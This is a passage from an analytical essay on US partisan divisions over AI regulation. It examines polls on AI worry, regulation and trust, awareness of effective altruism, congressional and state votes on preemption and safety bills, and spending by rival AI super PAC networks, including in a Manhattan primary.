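The partisan difference is clearer for atheism. In June 2015 Gallup asked people whether they would vote for a well-qualified atheist if their own party nominated one for president. Sixty-four per cent of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 19 points. Overall, 58% said yes that year and 60% in January 2020. But someone who would not vote for an atheist as president might still accept an atheist engineer's opinion on software.

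People also forgive a lot in their allies. The Public Religion Research Institute has asked whether an elected official who behaves immorally in private can still behave ethically in public life. Among white evangelical Protestants, 30% said yes in 2011 and 72% in October 2016, when Trump was the Republican candidate. Elon Musk has spoken in an interview about taking prescribed ketamine, and Republicans welcomed his help in 2024. Conservatives may therefore mind an AI researcher's private life mostly when they already think the researcher is on the other side.

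Experiments show that people's private lives can affect how others judge them on unrelated matters. In *The Fewer the Merrier?* (2013), Conley and colleagues asked people to rate couples who were either monogamous or openly non-monogamous. Participants rated the monogamous couples as better even at things like flossing their teeth and walking the dog. In *Global evidence of extreme intuitive moral prejudice against atheists* (2017), Gervais and colleagues described a serial killer to more than 3,000 people in 13 countries. Some participants chose whether he was more probably a teacher or a teacher who didn't believe in God, while for others the second option was a religious teacher. The second option can't be more probable, since both kinds of teacher are teachers, but participants chose it about twice as often when it described an atheist.

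In *Epistemic spillovers* (2019), Marks and colleagues asked participants to sort coloured shapes and let them consult other people for help. Participants preferred to consult people who shared their politics, even when others had been more accurate. If listeners take polyamory or atheism as a sign of left-wing politics, conservatives could similarly discount a warning about AI from a speaker known for either. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving Republicans and Democrats the same argument for AI safety and changing only what they are told about the speaker's private life.

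### Who has heard of effective altruism

Voters who have never heard of effective altruism can't be reacting to the private lives of effective altruists. It is hard to measure how many people have heard of it, because people claim to recognise terms that merely sound familiar. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* describes how Rethink Priorities tested for this by adding an invented term, "Globally neutral advocacy", to its list. In early 2025, about 8% of adults claimed to have heard of the invented term.

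People who said they knew effective altruism then had to explain it in their own words. Rethink Priorities judged their answers by a lenient standard, which allowed a vague reference to the movement's ideas, and a strict one, which required a clear reference to a core idea or to someone associated with the movement. Mentioning a scandal was enough, but answers copied from the internet didn't count.

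Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports an April 2022 survey of 6,130 people, in which 6.7% passed a lenient test of awareness and 2.6% passed a strict one. In October 2023, 16% of adults claimed to know the term, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* estimates real awareness at 3%, or about 1% on the strict test. In Rethink Priorities' second Pulse survey, of about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, 12% claimed awareness, 1–2% passed the lenient test and fewer than 1% passed the strict one. Better checks may explain part of the apparent decline since 2022.

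Rethink Priorities belongs to the movement, and its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* mentions that Open Philanthropy supported its surveys on AI. But an organisation trying to flatter the movement would be unlikely to report that only 1–2% of people recognised William MacAskill, the movement's leading philosopher, roughly the same share as for an invented name. Bankman-Fried's recognition was 20%.

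The few people who know the movement mostly like it. In 2025, 65–70% of them were positive and 20–28% negative, though these figures are rough because so few respondents qualify. *Pulse 2024* reports 51% positive and 38% negative among those who passed its strict awareness test, but only 39 people did, so the margin of error is about 16 points. In 2025, respondents who had heard of FTX rated the movement more than a point lower than those who had not (4.4 against 5.6 among those who passed the strict test), though people who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways too.

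The larger party comparison comes from people who had not heard of effective altruism and read a short description of it. Among them, 67% of Democrats responded positively and 4% negatively, compared with 50% and 10% of Republicans. The description mentioned comparing charities, global poverty, factory farming and risks from AI, but not polyamory, atheism or Bankman-Fried. Overall, positive responses had fallen from 64% in 2024 to 57%, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

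All these surveys came before Trump and his allies attacked the movement in September 2026, and Rethink Priorities doesn't appear to have published a later one. One effective altruist claimed that tens of millions of people had just learned to despise the movement. Another found that Wikipedia page views were lower than during the 2023 fight over OpenAI's board, and much lower than during the FTX collapse. But as the first person pointed out, someone on X who angrily reposts an attack may not look the movement up.

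### The arithmetic

Suppose that 3% of voters know the movement and half of those dislike it, which is 0.03 × 0.5 = 1.5% of voters. If all of them opposed an AI safety law only because effective altruists supported it, support would fall by 1.5 percentage points. The real effect would be smaller, since some of them would have opposed the law anyway, and other voters may support it because they like the movement. With the least favourable figures from 2025, 2% awareness and 28% dislike, the maximum is about half a point.

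The effect on the partisan gap could be larger if the dislike were concentrated in one party. If Republicans were a third of voters and all of the 1.5% were Republicans, support among Republicans could fall by 4.5 points. That is still too little to turn a popular policy into an unpopular one. But this calculation assumes that awareness stays low. If 20% of voters learned about effective altruism from the September campaign and half of them disliked it, overall support could fall by up to 10 points. The calculation also counts only people who know the movement by name. Voters who hear a trusted politician mock "doomers" may turn against AI safety without hearing of effective altruism.

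The small number of people who know the movement includes many who influence policy. In Rethink Priorities' data, awareness rises with income and education and is higher among graduates of elite universities, and many congressional staff, donors and journalists fit that profile. A bad reputation among 2,000 such people would barely change the results of a national poll, but it could affect who gets a meeting, whose draft a senator's office uses and which researcher a television producer calls.

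Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes how much one insider can matter. Officials had spent months negotiating an order that would have put AI models through a longer government review. In May 2026 Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it in a last-minute call, though Trump later signed a slimmer version at the urging of his chief of staff and Treasury secretary. Sacks's reasons for favouring light regulation have nothing to do with anyone's private life, but an adviser can more easily oppose people he finds ridiculous.

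Liberal commentators can be put off too. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, the writer finds the movement's popular ideas absurd and says that its prominence among people who fear AI "gives me a lot of pause". He still refuses to conclude that AI is fine, but some busy editors and donors will draw that conclusion.

### Whether to be open about it

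The case for discretion is that an audience will accept only so much strangeness at once. Peter Wildeford, who later co-founded Rethink Priorities, argued on LessWrong in 2014 that people have a limited number of "weirdness points" and should use them on what matters most. Someone asking a Baptist congressman to believe that AI could kill everyone has probably used all of them already. On this view, mentioning an open marriage at the same meeting risks weakening the main request for the sake of an unrelated subject. Leaving it out needn't seem secretive, since most professionals don't discuss their love lives at work.

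The opposite worry is that people who find out later will feel deceived. John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, found that people trusted someone who refused to answer an unflattering personal question less than someone who admitted to the behaviour. People tempted to withhold such information didn't expect this. But participants could see that the person was refusing to answer, so the results are a good reason not to dodge a direct question and a much weaker reason to volunteer the information to someone who never asked.

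Anthropic has already drawn criticism from both friends and enemies for playing down its ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei disowned the label in Wired and said it seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term", and an early employee said the movement wasn't a theme of the company. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the movement's own forum, contrasts those remarks with the company's many connections to the movement. A company can have such connections without sharing the label, but playing them down left Anthropic open to criticism. Gyges makes the same accusation about private life, so staying quiet hasn't prevented the charge of concealment.

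Openness about private life can harm people who didn't choose it. A researcher who speaks publicly about a relationship also exposes the other people in it, and a religious colleague may not want strangers to assume that everyone in the office lives that way. Openness can also help with some audiences. Miller has spoken publicly about being polyamorous and still addresses conservative audiences. One of his readers advised him to be equally frank about not being a Christian, because viewers would otherwise think he was pretending.

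The public should know about some private ties because they create conflicts of interest. The Blaze repeats a New York Post report that METR, which Anthropic had engaged to investigate its models' break-ins, began as part of an organisation led by a former housemate and colleague of Amodei. Living together years ago doesn't make an evaluator dishonest, but outsiders can't judge whether the tie matters unless they know about it. They would trust the evaluation more if METR or Anthropic told them about the tie than if they read about it in the Post. A grant-maker who is dating an applicant also has a conflict of interest, but could step aside from the decision without telling the newspapers why.

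## Whether voters have divided by party

Few voters know effective altruism well enough for it to change their minds about AI, but they could still have divided by party over AI itself. Whether they have depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Headlines often lump together general worry about AI, support for regulating it, trust in whoever would regulate it, and belief that it could cause a catastrophe. The partisan gap (Democrats minus Republicans) is close to zero in some polls about worry and 13 to 21 points in recent polls about regulation. When the Pew Research Center asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI, more Republicans than Democrats said they did.

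### Worry about AI

The most useful series of surveys comes from Pew, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

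Pew may have polled just as the two parties' levels of concern were crossing, so this result doesn't prove that AI isn't a partisan issue. In 2023, 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of −13 points (Democrats minus Republicans). Since then Republicans had become less worried and Democrats more so. If the gap had kept moving at the same pace, about seven points a year, it would have reached roughly +8 by June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) gives 52% of all adults as more concerned than excited that month, hardly any change, but this overall figure doesn't show whether the parties had moved in opposite directions.

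Republicans may have become less worried partly because Trump had returned to office. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of Democrats who were worried rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Biden was president.

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey from October 2025 also found little difference between the parties on AI's risks. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two of five levels of risk to society. Age mattered more, with 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 choosing those levels, compared with 44.1% of those 65 and over. In the report's tables, 75.6% of Republicans and 75.5% of Democrats expected AI to bring at least some benefit to society. The report's summary gives these figures as 84.2% and 74.1%, probably because of a copying error.

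More specific worries divide the parties more. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their household (The Star, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, 2026). Ipsos (2026) gives margins of error of 2.7 points for Democrats and 2.6 for Republicans. The margin for the gap is about 3.7 points (the square root of 2.7² + 2.6²), so a 14-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. However, Ipsos put 1,730 of its 4,531 respondents in a separate category for independents and others, so it was probably comparing firmer partisans than Pew was, which would make the gap larger.

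The largest gap on worry comes from a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 respondents by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. A Republican could think AI is very risky and still answer that the pace is about right, perhaps because of China. In the same poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with other countries an important aim of AI policy. So the 22-point gap on speed doesn't show that Republicans had stopped worrying since Wisconsin's survey a year earlier.

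### Support for regulation

Local politicians differed by party on regulating AI before the recent fights in Washington. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials, one in spring 2022 and one in May and June 2023, each with just over 500 respondents. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, the figures were 84% and 68%, so the gap had halved from 32 points to 16.

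The gap fell by 16 points, which is probably more than sampling error alone would explain. If each party made up half of each sample, the margin of error on the change would be about 11 points. But both surveys came before Biden's October 2023 order on AI, so they don't show how Republican officials responded after a Democratic president took up the issue.

Hatz and colleagues also found that the Democrats and Republicans among the officials mostly expected similar harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats were more supportive of nearly every policy, including taxes on companies and help for people who lost their jobs. A long-standing disagreement about the size of government would produce roughly this pattern, even if nobody had strong partisan feelings about AI.

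Two polls from October 2026 found that majorities in both parties wanted more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted it. Independents' lower support is a little surprising, because on a purely partisan issue they would normally fall between the parties. In Georgia, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI.

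The same Georgia voters divided much more over data centres, with 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed to building more, a gap of 32 points. Opponents' main complaints included the environmental impact, which already divides the parties, so views on data centres are a poor guide to views on dangerous models.

### Trust in whoever regulates

People can want regulation without trusting the government to do it well. In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans trusted it a lot or some, compared with 36% of Democrats. More Democrats than Republicans trusted the European Union (54% compared with about a third). Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

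Trump had been president for two months when Pew asked, and many Democrats were presumably thinking of him. If a Democrat wins in 2028, the gap on trust in the United States could easily reverse while opinions about AI stay the same. The difference between trust in the government and opinions about AI also helps explain why Democrats in the October polls were more eager for regulation, even though Republicans were running the government that would do it.

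Democrats and Republicans also differ in how much they trust AI companies. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), an online poll of 2,257 likely voters conducted that November, found that 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrust AI companies to prioritize safety enough. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry.

### Belief in catastrophe

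There is much less evidence on how views differ by party on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Among people who voted in 2020, 70% of Trump voters agreed, compared with 60% of Biden voters. The poll came a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, and before Trump had said much about AI.

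In the closest recent poll question, from AP-NORC in September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. This is encouraging for advocates of AI safety, but people can support human control without expecting to lose it. A Trump supporter who thinks the danger is a hoax would probably still favor human control.

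### The gaps compared

The table groups the figures by question.

| Answer | Source and date of poll | People polled | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worry** | | | | | |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, 2023 | US adults | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is a serious risk to society (top two of five levels) | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 2,519 adults | 48.7% | 47.0% | 1.7 |
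| Worried about AI taking jobs in the household | The Star, June 2026 | 4,531 adults | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| **Regulation** | | | | | |
| The government should regulate AI | Hatz and colleagues, 2022 | 524 local officials | 75% | 43% | 32 |
| | Hatz and colleagues, 2023 | 504 local officials | 84% | 68% | 16 |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | National sample | 74% | 61% | 13 |
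| The government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| **Trust** | | | | | |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 3,605 adults | 36% | 54% | −18 |
| Trust the European Union to regulate AI | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 3,605 adults | 54% | 33% | 21 |
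| Distrust AI companies on safety | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | 78% | 58% | 20 |

These gaps are small by American standards. In the June 2026 Ipsos poll, 9% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans approved of military strikes on Iran, a gap of −67. But the gaps on AI regulation are about as large as the gaps Gallup found on climate change in 2001, which later grew.

### Before and after the September attacks

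No question in these polls has results by party from both shortly before and after Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September 2026, so the polls can't show directly whether he changed Republicans' minds.

In both October polls, 61% of Republicans favoured more regulation, so he failed to turn most of them against it. He also didn't create the gaps between the parties, which already differed by 20 points on trust in AI companies in November 2025 and by 14 points on job losses in June 2026.

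Navigator Research's polling provides a rough check. Overall support for more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. If Republicans were two-fifths of the sample and their support had fallen by ten points, everyone else's would have had to rise by almost 17 points to produce that increase. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Republican support held up or rose. Republican support might have risen further if Trump had stayed quiet.

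The AP-NORC poll, taken ten days after Trump's remark, also found that 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI. That rating may be low mainly because his other ratings are low, rather than because of what he said. In June, Ipsos found that 35% approved of his performance overall and 29% approved of his handling of the economy.

### How the wording changes the answer

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's poll gave respondents an unattractive alternative to regulation, which was letting companies regulate themselves. Democrats distrust the companies more than Republicans do, so this wording may have raised the Democratic figure especially. Navigator Research asked about more regulation in general and found the same share of Republicans in favour but eight points fewer Democrats. Some of that eight-point gap could also come from differences between Georgia's likely voters and the country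 as a whole.

In December 2025, Fox News asked voters about a different trade-off. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose caution. Mentioning China probably widens the gap, because Republicans care more about competing with it. Mentioning the environment would similarly attract Democrats, while a question about bioweapons might not appeal to one party more than the other.

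Which party voters seem to prefer on AI depends partly on the answers a poll offers. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found 51% of registered voters preferring Democrats on AI and 46% preferring Republicans, which left almost nobody undecided. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. But the AP-NORC poll a few days later let people say they trusted neither party, and 39% did, while 23% chose Democrats and 21% Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would do better. Many voters who pick a party when they have to may have no real preference on AI.

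Poll sponsors know all this. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, published its poll during a fight over preemption. Navigator Research works with progressives and offers messaging advice alongside its results. The AI Policy Institute, which Tech Brew (2025) mentions among the organisations whose research shows cross-party agreement, campaigns for stricter rules on AI. An industry group could ask whether America should have one clear national standard or fifty conflicting ones, and would probably get a majority for preemption. Sponsors can also publicise only the results they like.

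Polls whose wording makes regulation sound sensible can still help measure the gap between the parties. Such wording tends to raise support in both, so it can exaggerate total support while leaving the difference roughly right. The difference becomes unreliable when the wording mentions a subject on which the parties already disagree, or when almost everyone says yes, which leaves little room for a gap to appear.

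### Perceived risk and ideology

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, detected no association between left–right ideology and support for regulating AI, though one would be expected if AI were already a normal left–right issue. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, as did people who knew more about it, but trust in government had no detectable association with support.

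Participants also chose between pairs of invented proposals for governing AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (about 56% against 44%). People who thought AI was risky favoured safety more strongly, while people on the left and right made similar choices.

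This is good evidence that opinion on AI doesn't have to follow ideology, but weaker evidence about Republicans and Democrats. Lundgren and Tallberg pooled seven countries in these analyses, and only about a seventh of the sample was American. If conservatives opposed regulation in the United States and supported it in Germany, the two could cancel out in the pooled results. Ideology is also not the same as party loyalty. And almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation" without accepting a particular law.

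The link between perceived risk and support for regulation also does not rule out partisanship. Republicans who come to believe Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax would report less risk and then want less regulation. In a statistical model that includes both ideology and perceived risk, that change would appear as an effect of perceived risk, even though it began with a politician.

### Voters who follow politics closely

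Under Zaller's model of how voters follow their leaders, the gap should open first among attentive voters. None of the polls in the table breaks down Democrats and Republicans by how closely they follow politics. Eom and colleagues come closest, finding that people who pay attention to news about the politics and ethics of new technology were more supportive of AI research and its funding. But they don't divide this group by party, so attentive Democrats and Republicans could hold opposite opinions and still produce the same average.

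The local officials are a rough substitute, since elected politicians presumably follow politics more than most people. Their 32-point gap in 2022 is larger than any gap on regulation among voters in the table, which fits the prediction. The gap then shrank, which also fits if national leaders weren't yet sending opposing messages about AI in early 2023. But officials differ from voters in many other ways, and the surveys are more than three years old.

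A proper test would take a fairly large poll. Suppose a poll includes 700 Democrats and 700 Republicans among 2,000 people, and half of each party follows politics closely. The party gap among attentive voters would be based on 350 people from each party, with a margin of error of about seven points. The difference between that gap and the gap among inattentive voters would have a margin of about ten points. The poll would probably detect the difference if the gap were 25 points among attentive voters and 12 among the rest, but it could easily miss the difference if the gaps were 20 and 14. To detect the parties dividing just as it began, a pollster would need to ask several thousand people the same question more than once.

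## What votes, bills and campaign money show

In recent polls, the partisan gap among voters on AI regulation was 13 to 21 points. In Congress, two votes in 2025 concerned the same ban on state AI laws. They were less than six weeks apart, and the partisan gap among members was 99 points in one and 2 points in the other.

House Republicans had put the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. The bill passed the House on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. No Democrat voted for it, and only two Republicans voted against it. But the bill was mainly about taxes and spending, and some members hadn't noticed the part about AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted no.

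On 1 July, the Senate voted on the ban alone and agreed by 99 to 1 to remove it, as Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had proposed. All 47 Democrats (counting the two independents) and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted for removal. The exception was Thom Tillis, a Republican who later broke with Trump over the danger from AI.

The Senate vote probably exaggerates how much the parties agreed. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, had been negotiating a five-year version with Blackburn. When she withdrew, the ban was certain to lose, and Cruz voted to remove it. Other Republicans who liked the idea had no reason to vote with the losing side either. The real gap between the parties on preemption was presumably between these two numbers.

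### State safety laws

New York's RAISE Act on safety protocols had Republican support in both chambers. The state Senate passed it in June 2025 by 58 to 1. Democrats held 41 seats, so at least 17 of the yes votes came from Republicans. The Assembly passed it by 119 to 22, and by the same reasoning at least 16 Republicans voted yes. The totals don't give the exact party split, but they limit how large the gap between the parties could have been. The percentages in the table are shares of the members who voted.

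| Vote | Total | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House: pass the budget bill containing the ban | 215–214 | 0% | 99% | −99 |
| US Senate: remove the ban | 99–1 | 100% | 98% | 2 |
| New York Senate: RAISE Act | 58–1 | at least 97% | at least 94% | −3 to 6 |
| New York Assembly: RAISE Act | 119–22 | at least 76% | at least 42% | −23 to 58 |

California's votes look more partisan. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The Senate gave it final approval by 30 to 9, when Democrats held 31 seats and Republicans held nine. In 2025 the Senate gave final approval to SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill on transparency and incident reporting, by 29 to 8, when Democrats held 30 seats and Republicans held ten. The totals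 are consistent with party-line votes, which would mean a 100-point gap between the parties on each bill, but they don't prove that the votes split that way.

California's vote totals can also make a bill look more bipartisan than it is. An earlier version of SB 1047 passed the Senate 32 to 1, but Democrats then held 32 seats, so it may have had no Republican votes. A bill needs a majority of all members to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

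Republicans couldn't have stopped any of these bills, because Democrats controlled both legislatures. The most influential opponents in California were Democrats. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress criticised SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though he signed SB 53 a year later.

### Who sponsors the federal bills

In Congress, where most safety bills never reach a vote, sponsorship is often the only evidence of what members support.

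| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Chuck Grassley (R), Chris Coons (D) and others | Protect AI workers who report dangers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal programme to assess advanced AI |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Regulate advanced AI |
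| Off-switch bill | Nathaniel Moran (R), Ted Lieu (D) | Require a shutdown control that a person operates |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | House Republicans, Ted Cruz (R) | Stop states from enforcing their own rules |
| Great American AI Act | Lori Trahan (D), Jay Obernolte (R) | Combine federal safety rules with preemption |

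Most of the bills on testing, shutdown and whistleblowers have sponsors from both parties. The proposals that go furthest, in either direction, are partisan. But a senator risks little by sponsoring a bill that party leaders will never bring to the floor, and one Republican sponsor doesn't mean that fifty others agree.

Proposals to preempt state AI laws have returned several times since the Senate vote. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a renewed push in late 2025. Congress left preemption out of that year's defence bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to override those laws.

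The Great American AI Act is the most serious attempt at a bargain. Leicht's *The Flood* describes it as a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce, and strengthen and fund the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, the industry would get preemption of many state laws on AI development.

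Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to one of the two big campaign networks, ran ads against Trahan. According to Leicht, the ads left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht liked the draft but doubts it could have passed. The discussion draft isn't yet a bill, and any bill the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished lapses in January 2027, so the draft's supporters would have to start again with Democrats in control.

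### The two campaign networks

Leading the Future, the campaign network that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million between them. The network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, although HR NEWS (2026) notes that its main committee reported raising only $50.3 million directly. The larger figure covers the whole network, including a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

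Its opponent is Public First, founded a few months later by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic forbade the use of its money on elections, and that Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million. The restriction probably limits election spending less than it seems to, because a group whose lobbying is already paid for can spend more of its other money on candidates.

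Each network has one super PAC for each party. Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. This lets the same donors appeal to voters who dislike each other. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future had praised a Utah Democrat as someone who had "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

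The advertisements often leave out AI. The first one for the Texan, Chris Gober, mentioned only American technology investment and the race with China, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes one in which Trump praises Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, and another about a Democrat who stands up to drug companies. A win for a candidate advertised this way is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

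The networks back both parties because most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party has that many. They also copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which punished its opponents and gave money to possible allies in either party. Leading the Future needs support from both parties more than Public First does, because the preemption it wants requires a new federal law. If Congress does nothing, California and New York keep their laws, an outcome Public First could accept.

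Leading the Future has supported candidates from both parties. Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* lists its three biggest beneficiaries at that point as Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. ($1.4 million), Melissa Bean ($1.1 million) and Ritchie Torres ($982,000). It also supported Obernolte in his California primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Its donors favor Republicans more when they give elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen's and Horowitz's total contributions at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, most of it to help Republicans. Democrats therefore have some reason to associate AI money with Republicans.

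### The race in Manhattan

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman and former employee of the software company Palantir, co-wrote the RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future made Bores its first target the following month, though Weigel thought he was far from the frontrunner. An early advertisement claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation.

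Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks on him started, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that wants AI regulation. Public First then came to his defence. On the eve of the vote, WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that all the advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field.

Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending in his favour vary more: $13.2 million in HR NEWS, $15 million in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and $19 million in ynet (2026), which relies on a Politico investigation. The lowest figure best fits Sledge's analysis of election filings, in which he found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores. The $19 million appears to include other groups that favour regulation.

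Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the votes counted, he had 35%, behind Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who had 39.1%. Jack Schlossberg was third with 11%. Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and Michael Bloomberg endorsed Lasher, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores.

The industry had defeated Bores, the man it wanted to make an example of, but Lasher also favoured AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Since both leading candidates favoured regulation, the result can't show whether Manhattan Democrats wanted it. We also can't know whether Bores would have done better or worse without the attacks, because they brought him most of his fame.

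Some of Leading the Future's donors seem to have regretted the race. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. That month OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### Adding up the money

After the primaries, both networks spent much less and mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Published totals for the whole campaign range from about $50 million to more than $110 million, largely because they count different things. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses independent expenditures, the legal term for spending on a candidate without coordinating with the candidate's campaign. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest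 general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, independent expenditures in filings to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| About $117 million | Public First's own figure ($63 million) plus at least $54 million for Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |

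The largest total probably includes costs such as staff, grants to other groups and advertisements on issues, which don't count as independent expenditures.

Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for groups that want regulation. The industry figure looks too low. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries alone at $27.4 million, and Stan adds about $10 million for the general election, for a total of roughly $37 million. The groups that want regulation still spent more by each of these counts, which counts against the view that they are poor campaigners facing rich companies.

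### How the candidates did

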